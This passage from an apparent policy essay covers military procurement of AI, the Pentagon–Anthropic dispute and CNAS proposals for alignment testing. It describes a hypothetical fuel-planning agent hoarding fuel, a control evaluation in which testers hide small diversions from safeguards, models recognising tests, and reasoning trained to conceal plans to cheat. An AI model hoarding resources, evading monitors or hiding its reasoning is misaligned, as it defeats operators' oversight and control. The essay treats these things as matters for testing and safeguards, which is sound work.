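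Supporters can argue that on an isolated network, the only alternative to an autonomous agent is no operation. Rivals are also moving toward autonomous agents. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, dates the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September 2025. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that in March 2026 the White House promised to adopt agentic AI quickly for network "defense and disruption". Yet Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the Army's own Cyber Institute at West Point, conclude that such systems are arriving faster than the means to deploy them responsibly.

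Directive 3000.09 doesn't require anyone to test for the hospital case, because it exempts cyber capabilities, but the Army can still do so. Its testers could put a mock hospital behind the target's router and record whether the target stopped working and what else did.

### Who sets the objective of a purchased model?

ECHOTRIBBLE's agents may run on a commercial language model, as many agents do. If so, the model's developer will have trained it before the Army receives it. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was largely about who decides what a model will do once the military has it.

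Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This account comes from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

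The two sides described the problem differently. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and opposed domestic surveillance on principle. Officials worried more about what the company had built into the model or might add later. In a March CNBC interview that CNAS cites, Emil Michael objected that Claude's built-in policy preferences would "pollute" the supply chain. In an internal memorandum, he cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts). He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and he feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was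 a misunderstanding.

The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal judge in San Francisco set aside one of two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court found the department "reasonably feared" a change to Claude's design that would stop it from performing national-security functions.

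Anthropic replied that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber". The majority also held that a good motive makes no difference. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

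The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, argues that a supplier can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". In its view, decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. This is a strong argument about who should have authority. The opposing danger is that the Secretary would have "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Anthropic put it in October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing. The second designation remains in force until a court changes it.

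When a military buys a model, the commander and the designer may want different things, so "the intended objective" could mean either one's objective. If Claude declined an order because Anthropic had trained it to, Anthropic would call it aligned and the commander would not. This conflict is at least visible, because Anthropic publishes the principles it trains Claude to follow.

The appeals court read the law to cover the risk that a person will "manipulate" a product, and it is doubtful that this includes a wrong objective that emerged from training without anyone choosing it. The department's main reasons, as the court described them, were a refusal, a power to make changes and a conversation, not a test in which Claude had pursued the wrong objective. An "any lawful use" clause wouldn't remove such an objective, because it binds the company and doesn't change the model's training.

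If the army builds its fuel planner on a purchased model and the planner hoards fuel, the army can reword its order, and the contractor that connected the model to the supply network can limit how much fuel the planner may hold. But only someone who can retrain the model can change what it has learned to pursue, and for a closed commercial model that is usually the developer. Repairing the planner would therefore require the same power over the weights that alarmed Michael. The army could avoid unwelcome changes by keeping a version it had already tested, but it would also keep that version's faults and would fall behind Hegseth's timetable within a month of the next release.

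### Testing and buying for alignment

CNAS proposes that the government treat alignment as a separate matter when it buys, tests and fields AI. Its most immediately useful proposal is the *control evaluation*, which assumes that the model is misaligned. A human team gets the same access as the model, such as to email or a code repository, and looks for ways to do harm without triggering the safeguards.

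For the fuel planner, the team would play a planner that wants a full depot and see how many tonnes they could hold back before anyone noticed. If the team held back 200 tonnes in 0.2-tonne portions, the army would know it needed to limit the running total, even if the real planner was harmless. Like a hazard analysis, this method doesn't require anyone to find out what the model has learned, but a capable model may find a strategy that the team missed.

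CNAS also wants test environments that closely imitate real military systems, so that models are less likely to recognise a test. It notes that researchers have barely studied whether a military setting makes models more likely to misbehave.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. Buyers would also do better to reward developers for disclosing what they find than to reject any model whose reasoning contains such a plan. If buyers rejected these models, developers who wanted the contract could train the reasoning to leave out such plans while the behaviour stayed the same, and buyers would lose a useful warning.

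Buyers also need to know how a model was trained, but developers don't want to reveal their methods. Cryptographic techniques can let a developer prove certain facts about its training data without sharing it, though CNAS acknowledges that it is more complicated to prove the broader properties that matter for trust while protecting trade secrets. The navy would also have to know which fact to ask for, because proof that the developer used the agreed simulator would be no help if every unknown ship in that simulator was silent.

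CNAS also recommends hiring alignment specialists, supporting independent evaluators, funding research that competing companies neglect, and giving outside experts security clearances in advance so the government can call on them in a crisis. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body that evaluates frontier models for the US government, to study whether models can deceive strategically or communicate covertly. It also advises buying from at least two independent developers, which is harder to do well while the Pentagon excludes one of the leading ones, although several others remain.

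CNAS calls the urgency of the Pentagon's strategy appropriate and doesn't ask it to slow down. It expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what armed forces can do with AI, because commanders will give broad access only to systems they can rely on. The department's 2022 plan similarly argued that responsible AI would speed adoption by overcoming hesitation. If that is right, some of the testing Hegseth regards as an obstacle would let the military use AI for more important work sooner. That testing needs staff, but officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division was unlikely to fill its seven empty posts.
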